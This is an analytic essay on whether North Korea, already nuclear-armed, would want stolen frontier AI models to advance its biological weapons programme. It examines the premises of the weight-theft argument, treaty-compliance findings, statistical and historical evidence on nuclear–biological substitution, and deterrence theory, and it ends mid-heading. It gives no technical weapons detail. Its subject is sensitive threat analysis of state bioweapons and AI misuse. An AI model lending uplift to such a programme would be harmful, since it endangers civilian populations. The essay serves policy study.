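# Why a Nuclear-Armed North Korea Might, or Might Not, Want AI Help with Biological Weapons

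## North Korea's weapons and the argument about stolen AI models

North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has missiles that can reach all of the United States. The US government says North Korea also runs an offensive biological weapons programme. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin, prepared for hostile use. In recent years, some people who work on AI policy have argued that developers must protect their most capable models from theft by states, because a state such as North Korea could steal one and use it to improve its biological weapons.

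The example is puzzling because a government that can already destroy a city with one missile does not obviously need another way to kill large numbers of people, least of all one that works slowly, is hard to control and breaks a treaty the government has joined. In economic terms, the question is whether the two weapons are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, having nuclear weapons lowers the demand for biological ones, and North Korea is a poor example. They are complements if having one raises the demand for the other. A nuclear arsenal might, for instance, make a state bolder about lesser attacks because its enemies would hesitate to retaliate. A state might also want biological weapons as insurance, in case an enemy destroys its nuclear weapons, blocks them or does not believe the threat to use them.

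### The nuclear arsenal and the law on its use

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many warheads it has. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated about 60 in January 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. It thinks the country may have produced enough fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, for at least 90. In August 2026 President Trump spoke of 57 weapons, and a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that estimates usually ranged from 80 to 120. Ahn then explained that his range came from private research organisations and that the South Korean military could not confirm it, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The arsenal does seem to be growing. Bae Ju-hyeon's *北 운용 핵탄두 상당히 증가* (2026), in the South Korean daily *Segye Ilbo*,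 reports that Shin Seung-gi of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told a forum in Seoul in December 2026 that the number of warheads North Korea could use had risen considerably.

The difference between 57 and 120 warheads hardly matters for the puzzle, since either number is enough to devastate South Korea and Japan. How quickly North Korea could launch them may matter more. SIPRI lists all of the country's warheads as stored, with none on missiles or at bases with operational forces, so they would need some preparation before launch. That delay gives an enemy a chance to attempt a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

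US intelligence agencies judge in their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, reprinted in part in NIPP's *Documentation* (2026), that North Korea has successfully tested intercontinental missiles able to hit any part of the United States. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in testimony included in the same collection that North Korea had displayed three warhead designs since 2016. He said one was a purported 5-kiloton device (about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb), probably meant for use within the region. A small nuclear weapon like this competes with biological weapons for battlefield roles much more directly than a city-destroying one does.

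North Korea has also published its own account of what the arsenal is for. On 8 September 2022 the Supreme People's Assembly, its legislature, passed a law on nuclear policy that permits nuclear use in five situations:

- an attack on the country with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction;
- a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the state leadership or the command of the nuclear forces;
- a deadly military attack on important strategic targets;
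- a wartime need to keep a war from widening or dragging on, and to take the initiative in it;
- any other catastrophic crisis for the state and its people that leaves nuclear weapons as the only answer.

North Korea can strike before any of the attacks on this list happens, as long as it judges the attack to be close. Another clause orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

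Much of this is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening to punish it (deterrence by punishment) or by making it fail (deterrence by denial). Under the automatic strike provision, for example, an enemy that killed the leadership would still face retaliation. The clause about taking the initiative goes well past deterrence, because it would let North Korea use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war that was going badly. The list does not include coercion, though a nuclear arsenal can serve that purpose too. Coercion here means using threats to make another state do something or give something up, which theorists also call compellence.

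Correll told Congress that Pyongyang believes its nuclear programme guarantees both the state's security and the regime's survival. Regime security is the ruling leadership's safety from threats at home and abroad, and leaders may want things that make them safer without making the country safer.

The 2022 law, then, assigns nearly all the major roles to nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks North Korea wants better biological weapons has to identify a role the law leaves open, or a reason its leaders would doubt that nuclear weapons can fill the roles assigned to them.

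### The treaties and the American accusation

North Korea has joined both of the main treaties on biological weapons. It acceded in 1989 to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use in war, and in 1987 to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The BWC allows a state to keep dangerous organisms for vaccines or protective research, in types and quantities that fit those uses. The same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend, and the BWC has no inspectorate to check what that intent is.

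The Biological Weapons Convention has a voluntary annual data exchange. More than 110 of the 186 member states took part in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). North Korea has filed once, in 1990, to report that it had nothing relevant to declare.

The State Department does not believe this. In the same report, which covers 2024, it assesses that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive BW program", has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, and is violating the convention. The department uses "violation" only where the US government has reached a determination, and "compliance concerns" where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It also finds Russia in violation, but expresses only concerns about the current activities of China and Iran.

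The department defines a biological warfare programme as a leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use or potential use as a weapon, and research alone can qualify. It claims that North Korea can produce agents for military purposes, can do modern genetic engineering (here it cites North Korea's own State Academy of Sciences, among others), could probably deliver agents covertly, and keeps improving its abilities through foreign scientific collaboration and equipment purchases. In the public text, the department does not claim that North Korea has a stockpile of finished biological weapons, though it keeps some of its findings for classified annexes.

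The phrase "leadership-approved" is the part of the definition most relevant to motive. If the finding is right, someone at the top of the North Korean state has at some point wanted biological weapons enough to authorise work on them.

The intelligence agencies use softer language. In the excerpts that NIPP reprints, they judge that China, Russia and North Korea "probably" maintain the knowledge and capability to produce and employ traditional pathogens and toxins. They say of North Korea alone that it "continues to pursue" pathogens causing "highly infectious or contagious diseases". A highly infectious agent makes people ill at a small dose, while a contagious agent spreads from person to person, and some agents are highly infectious but not contagious. Because the agencies wrote "or", their sentence would still be true if North Korea were working only on non-contagious agents. The difference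 matters greatly to a leader considering use, because a contagious agent brings a much greater risk of blowback, meaning harm to the attacker's own forces, population or allies.

In the reprinted assessment, the agencies write that North Korea maintains its chemical weapons capabilities and may use "such weapons" in a conflict or in an unconventional or clandestine attack. But Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, who presented the assessment, told the Senate in the same month that North Korea might use both its biological and chemical capabilities in those ways. Her version may rest on classified judgments or may just compress the longer text. Either way, her single sentence is weak evidence about biological use, because the written wording covers only chemical weapons.

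### How far to trust the public evidence

American agencies also differ in how sure they sound. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, judged that North Korea "probably" has a biological warfare programme and "almost certainly" has a chemical one, according to The Morung Express' *North Korea in 'strongest strategic position' in decades*. The State Department's coverage has varied too. The biological section of its 2018 compliance report dealt only with Russia, and the other country profiles appeared in the 2019 edition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The change may reflect new intelligence or a different decision by officials about what to publish.

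Elisa Harris, who worked on nonproliferation at the US National Security Council in the 1990s, compared the American and South Korean governments' public statements about North Korean biological weapons and found their assessments inconsistent. In a 2018 article for *PRISM*, the journal of the US National Defense University, John Parachini of the RAND Corporation warned that people could mistakenly neglect the programme or overstate it because so little is known about it.

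North Korea seems likely to have some kind of biological weapons programme. Every official American assessment cited here supports this, and the country has already shown that it is willing to build nuclear and chemical weapons in secret. The programme's size, its sophistication and whether it has produced usable weapons are much less certain.

There is even less evidence about motive. North Korea denies having a biological weapons programme, so it has published no doctrine for one comparable to its 2022 nuclear law. Outsiders have to infer its motives from what other states in its position have done, what such weapons could and could not achieve for it, and how it has behaved with the weapons it admits to having.

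### Wanting a weapon and wanting to use it

"Intent" can mean a decision to improve a biological capability (intent to develop) or a decision to use it against someone (intent to use). States often develop weapons without deciding to use them, as most nuclear-armed states have done since 1945.

A government deciding whether to develop a weapon weighs money, scientists, the risk of exposure and what it might one day need. When deciding whether to use one, it has to consider blowback, retaliation and attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. A strong argument that North Korea would never launch a biological attack might therefore be no reason to doubt its interest in research. Likewise, evidence of a laboratory is weak evidence of a plan to attack.

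### The theft argument in five premises

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, such as monitoring users and closing accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so theft is only an issue for models whose developers keep the weights private.

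The benefit of stealing a model is its uplift, meaning how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the other means open to it. A state programme already has trained scientists, laboratories and perhaps foreign partners, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. A stolen model provides uplift only if it lets the programme do more than it could with those resources.

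With these terms, the theft argument runs as follows.

1. North Korea can steal the weights of a frontier model.
2. It can run the model once it has them.
3. It wants better biological weapons.
4. The model would help it to get them.
5. The result would raise the danger to other people.

The public record partly supports the first premise. In the excerpts that NIPP reprints, the intelligence agencies call North Korea's cyber programme sophisticated and agile, and say its aims include espionage "to fill gaps in the regime's weapons programs". They add that it increasingly relies on insiders, including IT workers who use false credentials to get jobs at foreign companies, and that this threatens even well-defended targets. Gabbard said North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. None of this proves that it could steal the weights of a frontier model, which are large files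 that developers have strong reasons to guard, but it already uses relevant methods and has succeeded against other targets.

The second premise concerns hardware. The fourth depends on how much the model would add to a programme that already exists. In its entry on China, the U.S. Department of State judges that the country could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. Its entry on North Korea includes no such judgment, which is a small but telling difference. The department also notes elsewhere in the report that the partnership treaty North Korea signed with Russia in June 2024 provides for scientific cooperation in both biology and artificial intelligence. If Russia delivers on that, North Korea will have a source of help that doesn't involve theft, and a stolen model would add less.

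The fifth premise clearly holds if North Korea would use the improved weapons or threaten to. If it would only keep them in reserve, the danger to others would have to come from something else, such as an accident, a sale, or a later leader with different intentions.

The State Department's finding is not enough to establish the third premise. A programme that dates from the 1960s might survive on habit and a modest budget, even if nobody at the top cares much whether it improves. The theft argument, as people usually put it, works only if North Korea's leaders want to improve the programme enough to spend scarce computing power and scientific talent on it, when the same stolen model could also help them with missiles, hacking or making money.

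## Whether nuclear weapons replace biological ones: the record of other states

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and most of the nine besides North Korea seem to have also had a biological weapons programme. Some ended their programmes once they had the bomb and others continued, so their histories offer a rough test of whether nuclear weapons replace biological ones.

If nuclear and biological weapons are substitutes, a government with nuclear weapons should rarely start a biological programme, and one that already has a biological programme should close it or let it shrink. If they are complements, nuclear-armed governments should start and enlarge biological programmes more often than other governments. The two might also be largely unrelated because they serve different purposes.

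A government that fears its neighbours may seek every weapon it can get, so it may have both nuclear and biological programmes even if neither makes the other more attractive. What a state does with its biological programme after it acquires nuclear weapons is therefore better evidence of whether one replaces the other than the fact that it has had both.

The popular version of the substitutes view is that chemical and biological weapons are the "poor man's atomic bomb". *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traces the phrase to the late 1940s. It separates the claim that these weapons have spread widely and fast from the claim that states unable to get nuclear weapons want chemical and biological ones as a cheap replacement. American officials were making both claims by the late 1980s. William Webster, then director of the CIA, told the Senate in 1989 that as many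 as 20 states might be developing chemical weapons and that at least 10 were working on biological ones.

The poor states to which this argument is attributed have hardly ever made it themselves. SIPRI's researchers said in 1971 that they had never heard it from a "poor man". The only leader Poor Toulabi knows to have made it publicly is Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who did so in 1988 as speaker of Iran's parliament. Iraq had been attacking Iran with chemical weapons for years by then, and Poor Toulabi thinks Rafsanjani mostly wanted Iran to be able to retaliate in kind.

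If the thesis is right about motive, North Korea would be an unusual state to seek biological weapons. It is poor, but it has had nuclear weapons since 2006.

### Two statistical tests

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested the relationship statistically. They recorded which countries were pursuing or possessed each type of weapon in each year from 1945 to 2000. They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state not already pursuing a weapon will start in a given year. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles that chance, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it halves it.

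"Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?", a 2014 study by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, found that countries seeking one type of weapon, whether nuclear, biological or chemical, are generally more likely to seek the others. But countries that acquire nuclear weapons become less interested in pursuing the other two types, and in some cases are willing to give them up.

Poor Toulabi reran the analysis from their files and got the same numbers. Pursuing nuclear weapons roughly doubled the chance that a state would start pursuing biological ones. The ratio was 2.3, but it fell to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant once the model also accounted for things like income, alliances and domestic unrest. Having nuclear weapons cut the chance by a factor of more than a million.

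No influence on a government is that strong, and the number seems to result from which states were left to count. A state that already has a biological programme cannot start one, so it drops out of the comparison. In this data, five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and South Africa) already had biological weapons when they got the bomb. If none of the few remaining nuclear-armed states starts a programme, a hazard model will produce a ratio of practically zero.

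Poor Toulabi calls this survivorship bias, and the objection looks decisive against the near-zero ratio. It does not apply to the other half of the finding, that some states gave up their other weapons after getting nuclear ones. The individual histories are better evidence on that point.

He also objects to the data. Horowitz and Narang counted 16 states that pursued biological weapons and 11 that possessed them, and they gave priority to US government information when sources disagreed. For Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, their main or only source was a table by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress. The office had only listed countries named in earlier publications, and it warned that the table was not authoritative. Horowitz and Narang gave all four countries the same dates, 1988 to 1993, though the table contained no dates.

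Another problem, according to Poor Toulabi, was that Horowitz and Narang did not define "pursuit" or "possession", so a country with a capable chemical industry could be counted the same way as one with a stockpile. They also listed Iraq as possessing chemical weapons through 2000, but the American inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

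Poor Toulabi rebuilt the dataset for 1946 to 2010 with stricter rules. A state counts as pursuing weapons if it decides to start a programme to produce them, and as possessing them once it decides to produce and stockpile them. The ability to make them is not enough. Where he knew of no decision, he accepted evidence of the activity itself. He listed 42 known or suspected chemical weapons programmes and concluded that 21 never existed. He also listed 21 known or suspected biological weapons programmes, concluded that nine never existed, and could not determine whether China's did.

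Under these rules, he goes with open sources when they conflict with a government claim that nobody can check. That guards against errors like the American claims about Iraq before 2003, or the long-standing suspicion of a Libyan biological programme that turned out not to exist, but it also makes it easier to miss a well-hidden programme. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States correctly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, though outsiders could hardly have confirmed it at the time. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) recounts that an accidental release from a military biological institute caused the outbreak.

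With the new data, the near-zero ratio disappears:

| Condition | Effect on starting a biological programme, simple model | With control variables |
|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons | 0.84 (not significant) | 1.99 (not significant) |
| Pursuing nuclear weapons | 2.60 (significant) | 1.65 (not significant) |

Toulabi concludes that neither having nor pursuing nuclear weapons has a significant effect, which is slightly stronger than his numbers support. His estimates are also very uncertain. His standard errors imply that the true ratio for having nuclear weapons could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 in the simple model, and from about 0.8 to 5 with the controls. These results cannot rule out that nuclear weapons cut the demand for biological ones by two thirds, or that they double it.

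The study has over 7,000 observations (one for each country in each year), but only ten states pursued biological weapons after 1946, so more data of the same kind would not help much. By Poor Toulabi's dates, South Africa is the only one of the ten that started around or after the time it got nuclear weapons. The estimate for nuclear-armed states may therefore depend largely on one unusual country.

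One of the control variables does point towards substitution. States with a nuclear-armed ally were less than half as likely to start a biological programme (a ratio of 0.41), perhaps because their ally's arsenal already protected them. North Korea was an exception. It signed defence treaties with both the Soviet Union and China in 1961, and Poor Toulabi dates the start of its pursuit of biological weapons to 1964.

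He lists North Korea as still pursuing biological weapons in 2010, when his data end, but never possessing them. Horowitz and Narang list it as pursuing them from 1965 and possessing them from 1988. He distrusts unverified American accusations and removed nine countries from the biological weapons list, but he kept North Korea on it, which makes the existence of a programme somewhat more believable. He found too little evidence to conclude that it had a stockpile, and the State Department's public text does not claim one either.

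Neither test covers North Korea as a nuclear power, because both end in 2000, six years before it first detonated a nuclear device. Under either set of dates, it had started its biological programme by the mid-1960s.

### What the other nuclear powers did

The individual histories are more informative than the averages, because they include motives.

| Country | First nuclear weapon | Biological programme since 1946, as Poor Toulabi dates it |
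|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Weapons until 1972 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | Weapons from 1935 to beyond 2010 |
| Britain | 1952 | Pursuit until 1956 |
| France | 1960 | Pursuit from 1948 to 1967 |
| China | 1964 | Could not determine |
| Israel | Late 1960s, never declared | Weapons from 1948 to beyond 2010 |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | Pursuit from 1981, weapons from 1984 to 1993 |
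| North Korea | 2006 | Pursuit from 1964 to beyond 2010 |

India and Pakistan, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on his list of suspected biological programmes. The United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones. Russia, Israel and North Korea kept both, if the coding is right, and South Africa gave up both within a few years. A simple count of which states stopped and which continued therefore does not settle whether nuclear weapons replace biological ones.

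The American programme began during the Second World War with the declared purpose of retaliation. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use such weapons first. The programme's ambitions grew after the war. It had about 3,400 staff during the Cold War, and by the late 1950s they were concentrating on attacks that could cover large areas. Poor Toulabi thinks only the American and Soviet programmes ever had both the aim and the means of killing on a nuclear scale.

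That put the American biological programme in direct competition with the nuclear arsenal. By the time President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, the government had decided that nuclear weapons were enough for strategic deterrence and would also deter a biological attack by others. Public opinion at home and abroad also played a part, as did the prospect of a treaty, since Britain had drafted a ban that became the Biological Weapons Convention.

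The United States fits the substitutes view, but it was slow to give up biological weapons. It had held both kinds of weapon for about 25 years and still had nearly 80 tons of biological weapons when Nixon renounced them, according to Pilch and Pomper. It probably also had a selfish reason to want a ban, since a country with thousands of nuclear weapons has little to lose if everyone gives up a cheaper way of killing on the same scale. An official American report had warned in 1945 that many countries, large and small, could develop biological weapons without vast expense.

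Britain had stopped earlier, in 1956, four years after its first nuclear test, choosing not to move from research to strategic biological weapons. France ended its programme in 1967, seven years after its first test. Poor Toulabi attributes both decisions to changes in budgets and defence priorities. A new nuclear force tends to change both, so the timing fits the view that nuclear weapons replace biological ones, although a government short of money might have dropped the biological work anyway.

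Canada is a useful check because it never had nuclear weapons of its own and still renounced biological weapons in December 1969, a few weeks after Nixon did. Its programme depended heavily on cooperation with the Americans and the British. It also shows how little a country's leaders may have to do with such a programme. Canada had no formal policy on chemical and biological weapons until the 1960s, its cabinet rarely discussed them until late in that decade, and bureaucrats made most of the important decisions. Successive governments would not admit that Canadian scientists were still involved in offensive research with their allies. The scientists resented this, particularly because it weakened their position as equal partners.

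The Soviet Union is the hardest case to reconcile with the substitutes view. It signed the convention in April 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme, which at its peak employed about 65,000 people, nearly twenty times as many as the American one had. Its biological weapons were for killing very large numbers of people, which it could already do with its missiles, whereas South Africa's, as described below, did a job that nuclear weapons could not.

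Pilch and Pomper, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, describe several reasons why the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Genetic engineering arrived at about the same time as the Biological Weapons Convention, and together they gave the Soviet Union a chance to pull ahead of countries that were giving up these weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a respected scientist, used his influence to promote the expansion. General Yefim Smirnov led it under a new directorate of the General Staff. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian.

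Several insiders have indicated that in the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme may have focused on China, although the United States is usually assumed to have been its target. The two countries fought along their border in 1969, and Moscow privately considered a nuclear strike on China's young nuclear programme. Soviet weapons scientists have said that China's enormous population was a key reason for their work in this period.

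These recollections come from people whose careers depended on the work and who had reasons to make it sound necessary, so it is hard to judge the strategic case from them. If the recollections are accurate, though, a government willing to consider a nuclear strike on an enemy still wanted biological weapons against the same enemy.

American suspicions continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the State Department's compliance report now finds Russia, like North Korea, in violation of the convention. Pilch and Pomper wrote in 2020 that three military institutes from the Soviet period were still the core of Russia's military biological work. They said analysts widely regarded that work as both offensive and defensive, but that outsiders knew few specifics. If the State Department is right, even an arsenal of thousands of warheads does not reliably end a state's interest in biological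 weapons. The finding about Russia rests partly on intelligence that nobody outside government can check, so Poor Toulabi's warnings apply to it as much as to the finding about North Korea.

South Africa's white minority government began a biological programme with far more modest aims in 1981, at about the time it was building its first nuclear bombs. It wanted weapons for assassination, sabotage and fighting insurgents. Nuclear bombs were no substitute, because they are useless for killing one opponent quietly. The two main laboratories for chemical and biological work had around 160 technical employees, only a few of whom knew about the offensive side. The government wound the programme down as majority rule approached, partly to keep the public from finding out and partly to keep the weapons from its successors.

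Iraq, which never got a nuclear weapon, comes closest to the case of a state seeking biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Iraqi officials said they had wanted biological weapons as a stopgap deterrent because a nuclear programme would take so long. Even so, only about 100 people worked on the biological effort in the 1980s, compared with several thousand on the nuclear one. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz doubts that biological weapons can work well as a deterrent, because they are slow and unpredictable and an attack with them requires so much secrecy.

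### Which record North Korea's resembles

North Korea, like Iraq, may have first wanted biological weapons as a stopgap, since in 1964 it had no nuclear weapons and no early prospect of them. The need for a stopgap should have weakened after its first nuclear test in 2006. If American assessments are right that the biological programme continues, either the country's leaders have found another purpose for it or they have simply never closed it.

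The American, British and French decisions are a poor guide to what Pyongyang would do. All three governments belonged to one alliance, and by 1969 the United States had so many nuclear weapons, in so many places, that no enemy could expect to destroy them all in a first strike. North Korea has far fewer and has good reason to worry about a disarming strike, so a North Korean official would find it harder to argue that nuclear weapons are enough. North Korea also has no free press or electorate that could make biological weapons embarrassing for the government.

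The North Korean programme's history looks more like that of the Soviet programme than South Africa's. Both programmes began before the country had nuclear weapons, and both belonged to closed states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then, according to the United States, violated it. North Korea's programme is probably closer in scale to South Africa's, since the country cannot afford anything like the Soviet programme's 65,000 staff. It may also share South Africa's interest in killing individuals. In 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

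None of these comparisons involves a nuclear-armed state deciding to start a biological weapons programme, which is the decision the statistical tests are meant to measure. North Korea decided to start its programme more than forty years before its first nuclear test. Starting a programme requires money, scientists and a willingness to risk exposure, whereas an existing one continues until somebody decides to end it. Ending it is also risky, because the records and the people remain, and a government that has always denied the programme may have to explain them.

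Poor Toulabi also compared the combinations of conditions under which states have ended their programmes. Some stopped pursuing biological weapons after a change of regime, and others when they faced no serious external threat and little domestic unrest. The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and regards the United States and South Korea as mortal threats, so on this evidence the programme would probably continue even if the leadership had little interest in it.

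The Soviet expansion of the 1970s is the one clear case here of a state with a large nuclear arsenal deciding to greatly improve an old biological programme. It happened when a new technology seemed likely to produce better weapons, a prominent scientist pressed for them, and the leadership was willing to pay for an enormous organisation. The United States had just given up its biological weapons, although its scientists had access to much the same biology.

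## Deterrence: what biological weapons could add to a nuclear arsenal

North Korea has had nuclear weapons for about twenty years, so it no longer needs biological weapons as the stopgap deterrent that Iraq wanted. Biological weapons would help it deter an attack today only if they could do something its nuclear warheads cannot, or serve as a backup if the warheads failed.

### What a deterrent threat needs

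Deterrence by punishment depends on how much harm an enemy thinks it would suffer in retaliation for an attack, and how likely it thinks that harm is. The American theorist Glenn Snyder modelled this as a calculation, and the political scientist Susan Martin later wrote it as an inequality, which Howard (2016) reproduces. The would-be attacker multiplies the harm by its likelihood and holds back if the result is greater than its expected gain.

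To make that product large, a state must be able to do great harm even after a first strike against it. It also has to communicate the threat, since a threat cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. And the threat has to be credible, meaning the enemy believes the state would carry it out even if this brought on something worse.

North Korea's nuclear weapons do fairly well by these standards. The country has tested them, paraded its missiles and published a law on when it would use them. The law's automatic strike clause is meant to keep the threat credible even if an enemy kills the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, at the start of a war. The weapons are weakest on survivability, because warheads in storage take time to prepare for launch.

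Biological weapons are nearly the reverse. They might well survive a first strike, because a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2003) reports that American intelligence failed to identify many of Iraq's key biological facilities before the 1991 Gulf War, including the main production plant. But biological weapons have trouble meeting the other three conditions.

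### Koblentz's three objections

Gregory Koblentz accepts that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, but he argues that a state could not count on it. He made this argument in 2003 and again in 2015 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where he set out three differences between the two kinds of weapon.

He first argues that the effects of biological weapons are uncertain. A nuclear explosion does its damage at once, and experts know from decades of testing how much heat, blast and radiation to expect. The effects of a biological weapon are delayed and vary with the environment and with how the organism and its victims interact. No state can test such a weapon realistically without experimenting on huge numbers of people. An attacker that chooses its own moment can reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but a state retaliating after a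 surprise attack may be unable to choose the time or place. The effects are therefore least predictable in retaliation, the role that matters most for deterrence.

Defences can also reduce the harm from a biological attack, whereas nothing protects a city against the effects of a nuclear one. Defenders have masks, air filters, vaccines and drugs, and the days between infection and illness give them some time to notice and respond. Koblentz thinks that even if these defences are not all ready all the time, their existence stops a state from being confident that its retaliation would do unacceptable damage.

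His own evidence for this is mixed. In December 2002, with war in Iraq approaching, the United States launched a smallpox vaccination campaign. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the planned 440,000 civilians. Koblentz also argues in the same article that attackers have a strong overall advantage in biological warfare, partly because a new vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million and typically took eight to ten years to develop. So his objection is only that the retaliating state could not be sure of success, which does not mean the other side would be safe.

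Defences have improved since he wrote. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, see promise in the technologies that COVID-19 brought into use, but they also take seriously the warning that America's political failures in the pandemic could give hostile powers a new interest in these weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* is much more pessimistic, and argues that genetically engineered weapons favour the attacker and are extremely difficult to defend against. The pandemic offers some evidence for both views, since vaccines arrived within about a year but well over a million people had died by then.

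Koblentz's last objection is that biological weapons depend on secrecy. Because defences exist, an attack relies heavily on surprise, which requires keeping the weapon secret. To make a convincing threat, a government would have to admit to breaking international law and reveal something about what it had and how it would deliver it. The more it revealed, the better its enemy could prepare. The United States and the Soviet Union could display their missiles during the Cold War because doing so did not help the other side survive an attack.

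Secrecy is also an unreliable way to protect a deterrent, because one defector can reveal it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of how many facilities the Soviet programme had.

Koblentz gives North Korea as one of two examples of secrecy defeating a biological deterrent. In the late 1960s, the country's leaders reportedly behaved aggressively because they mistakenly believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully. North Korea then moderated its behaviour and reassessed the weapons' value as a deterrent. Koblentz takes this account from Joseph Bermudez, a specialist on the North Korean military, and it is hard to check. Poor Toulabi dates North Korea's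 pursuit of biological weapons only to 1964 and found too little evidence to conclude that it ever had a stockpile, so the weapons its leaders had in mind may have been mostly chemical. Still, if the account is right, North Korea has already tried this kind of deterrence once and it failed.

The other example is Iraq, which kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads during the 1991 war. Their commanders had advance permission to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States did not learn of this until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995, so it cannot have deterred them. North Korea's automatic strike clause is similar, but North Korea published it.

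Koblentz accepts that biological weapons could have two smaller roles in deterrence. A state might deter a biological attack by threatening to respond in kind, or the weapons might add a little to an enemy's general reluctance to start a war. North Korea would have little reason to threaten the United States with a response in kind, because the United States gave up its biological weapons more than fifty years ago, unless leaders in Pyongyang think it secretly kept some.

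### Two attempts to rescue the idea

Koblentz was partly answering Martin, who had argued in 2002 that biological weapons appeal to states because of their value as a deterrent. Martin thought them poorly suited to the battlefield. She granted that their effects are less certain than those of nuclear weapons, but argued that their potential destructiveness makes up for this. In her view, even a small chance of successful biological retaliation should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. She expected small states to benefit too and, Koblentz reports, predicted a "biological revolution" with an even more profound impact than the nuclear one.

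Her argument follows from the inequality. If retaliation might kill a million people and has a 5% chance of succeeding, the attacker is accepting an average of 50,000 deaths, and few things a government could gain from a war of choice are worth that. This is a good reply to the objection about uncertain effects. It also partly answers the one about defences, which lower the probability of success without bringing it to zero. It doesn't solve the problem of secrecy, because an attacker that has never heard of the weapon will put the likelihood of retaliation with it at zero.

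The second attempt came from Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes and was worried about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. In 2015 he proposed "winter-safe deterrence", meaning military force that could meet the deterrence goals of today's nuclear-armed states without risking nuclear winter. The options he considered included small nuclear arsenals, conventional missiles, cyber weapons and non-contagious biological weapons. He wrote that the biological weapons "could work well if deterrence required threatening large human populations".

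The suggestion drew harsh criticism online, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists hosted a debate, where Koblentz gave his three objections. Martin Furmanski, a medical historian, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, also argued that the weapons were too unpredictable in their effects and too easy to defend against. Two of the critics seemed to disagree about how hard the weapons are to make. Gigi Kwik Gronvall wrote that most countries had the technical capability to develop them, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described states and other groups that had tried repeatedly and failed. In his reply, *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, Baum said he was unsure how to resolve this. Part of the answer may be that a country can have the necessary scientists and equipment and still be unable to produce a working weapon, let alone one reliable enough to stake its survival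 on.

Baum conceded that the objections were "well taken" and asked whether advances in technology might remove them. He later went further in *Debate Page*, his web page recording the whole exchange, where he says the debate produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons are "not so promising after all".

The answer to his question about technology differs between the objections. Better science could make a weapon's effects more predictable. It could also favour either weapons or defences, and in 2003 Koblentz thought nobody knew which. The objection about secrecy holds up best, because it is much harder to see how better science could remove the need for it. That need comes from the treaty and from a warned enemy's ability to prepare.

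A government could claim to have biological weapons without saying which ones. This would give defenders little information they could use, but also little reason to believe the claim. North Korea might not even have to make the claim, since the US government already says publicly that North Korea has a biological weapons programme.

A leader might also believe that biological weapons deter, whether or not they do. Edwards (2015), in *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*, suggested that what makes these weapons abominable may add to their appeal, and asked how to keep military strategists from accepting the idea that they deter. If the story about the late 1960s is true, North Korea's leadership believed it at least once.

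### Whether enough warheads would survive

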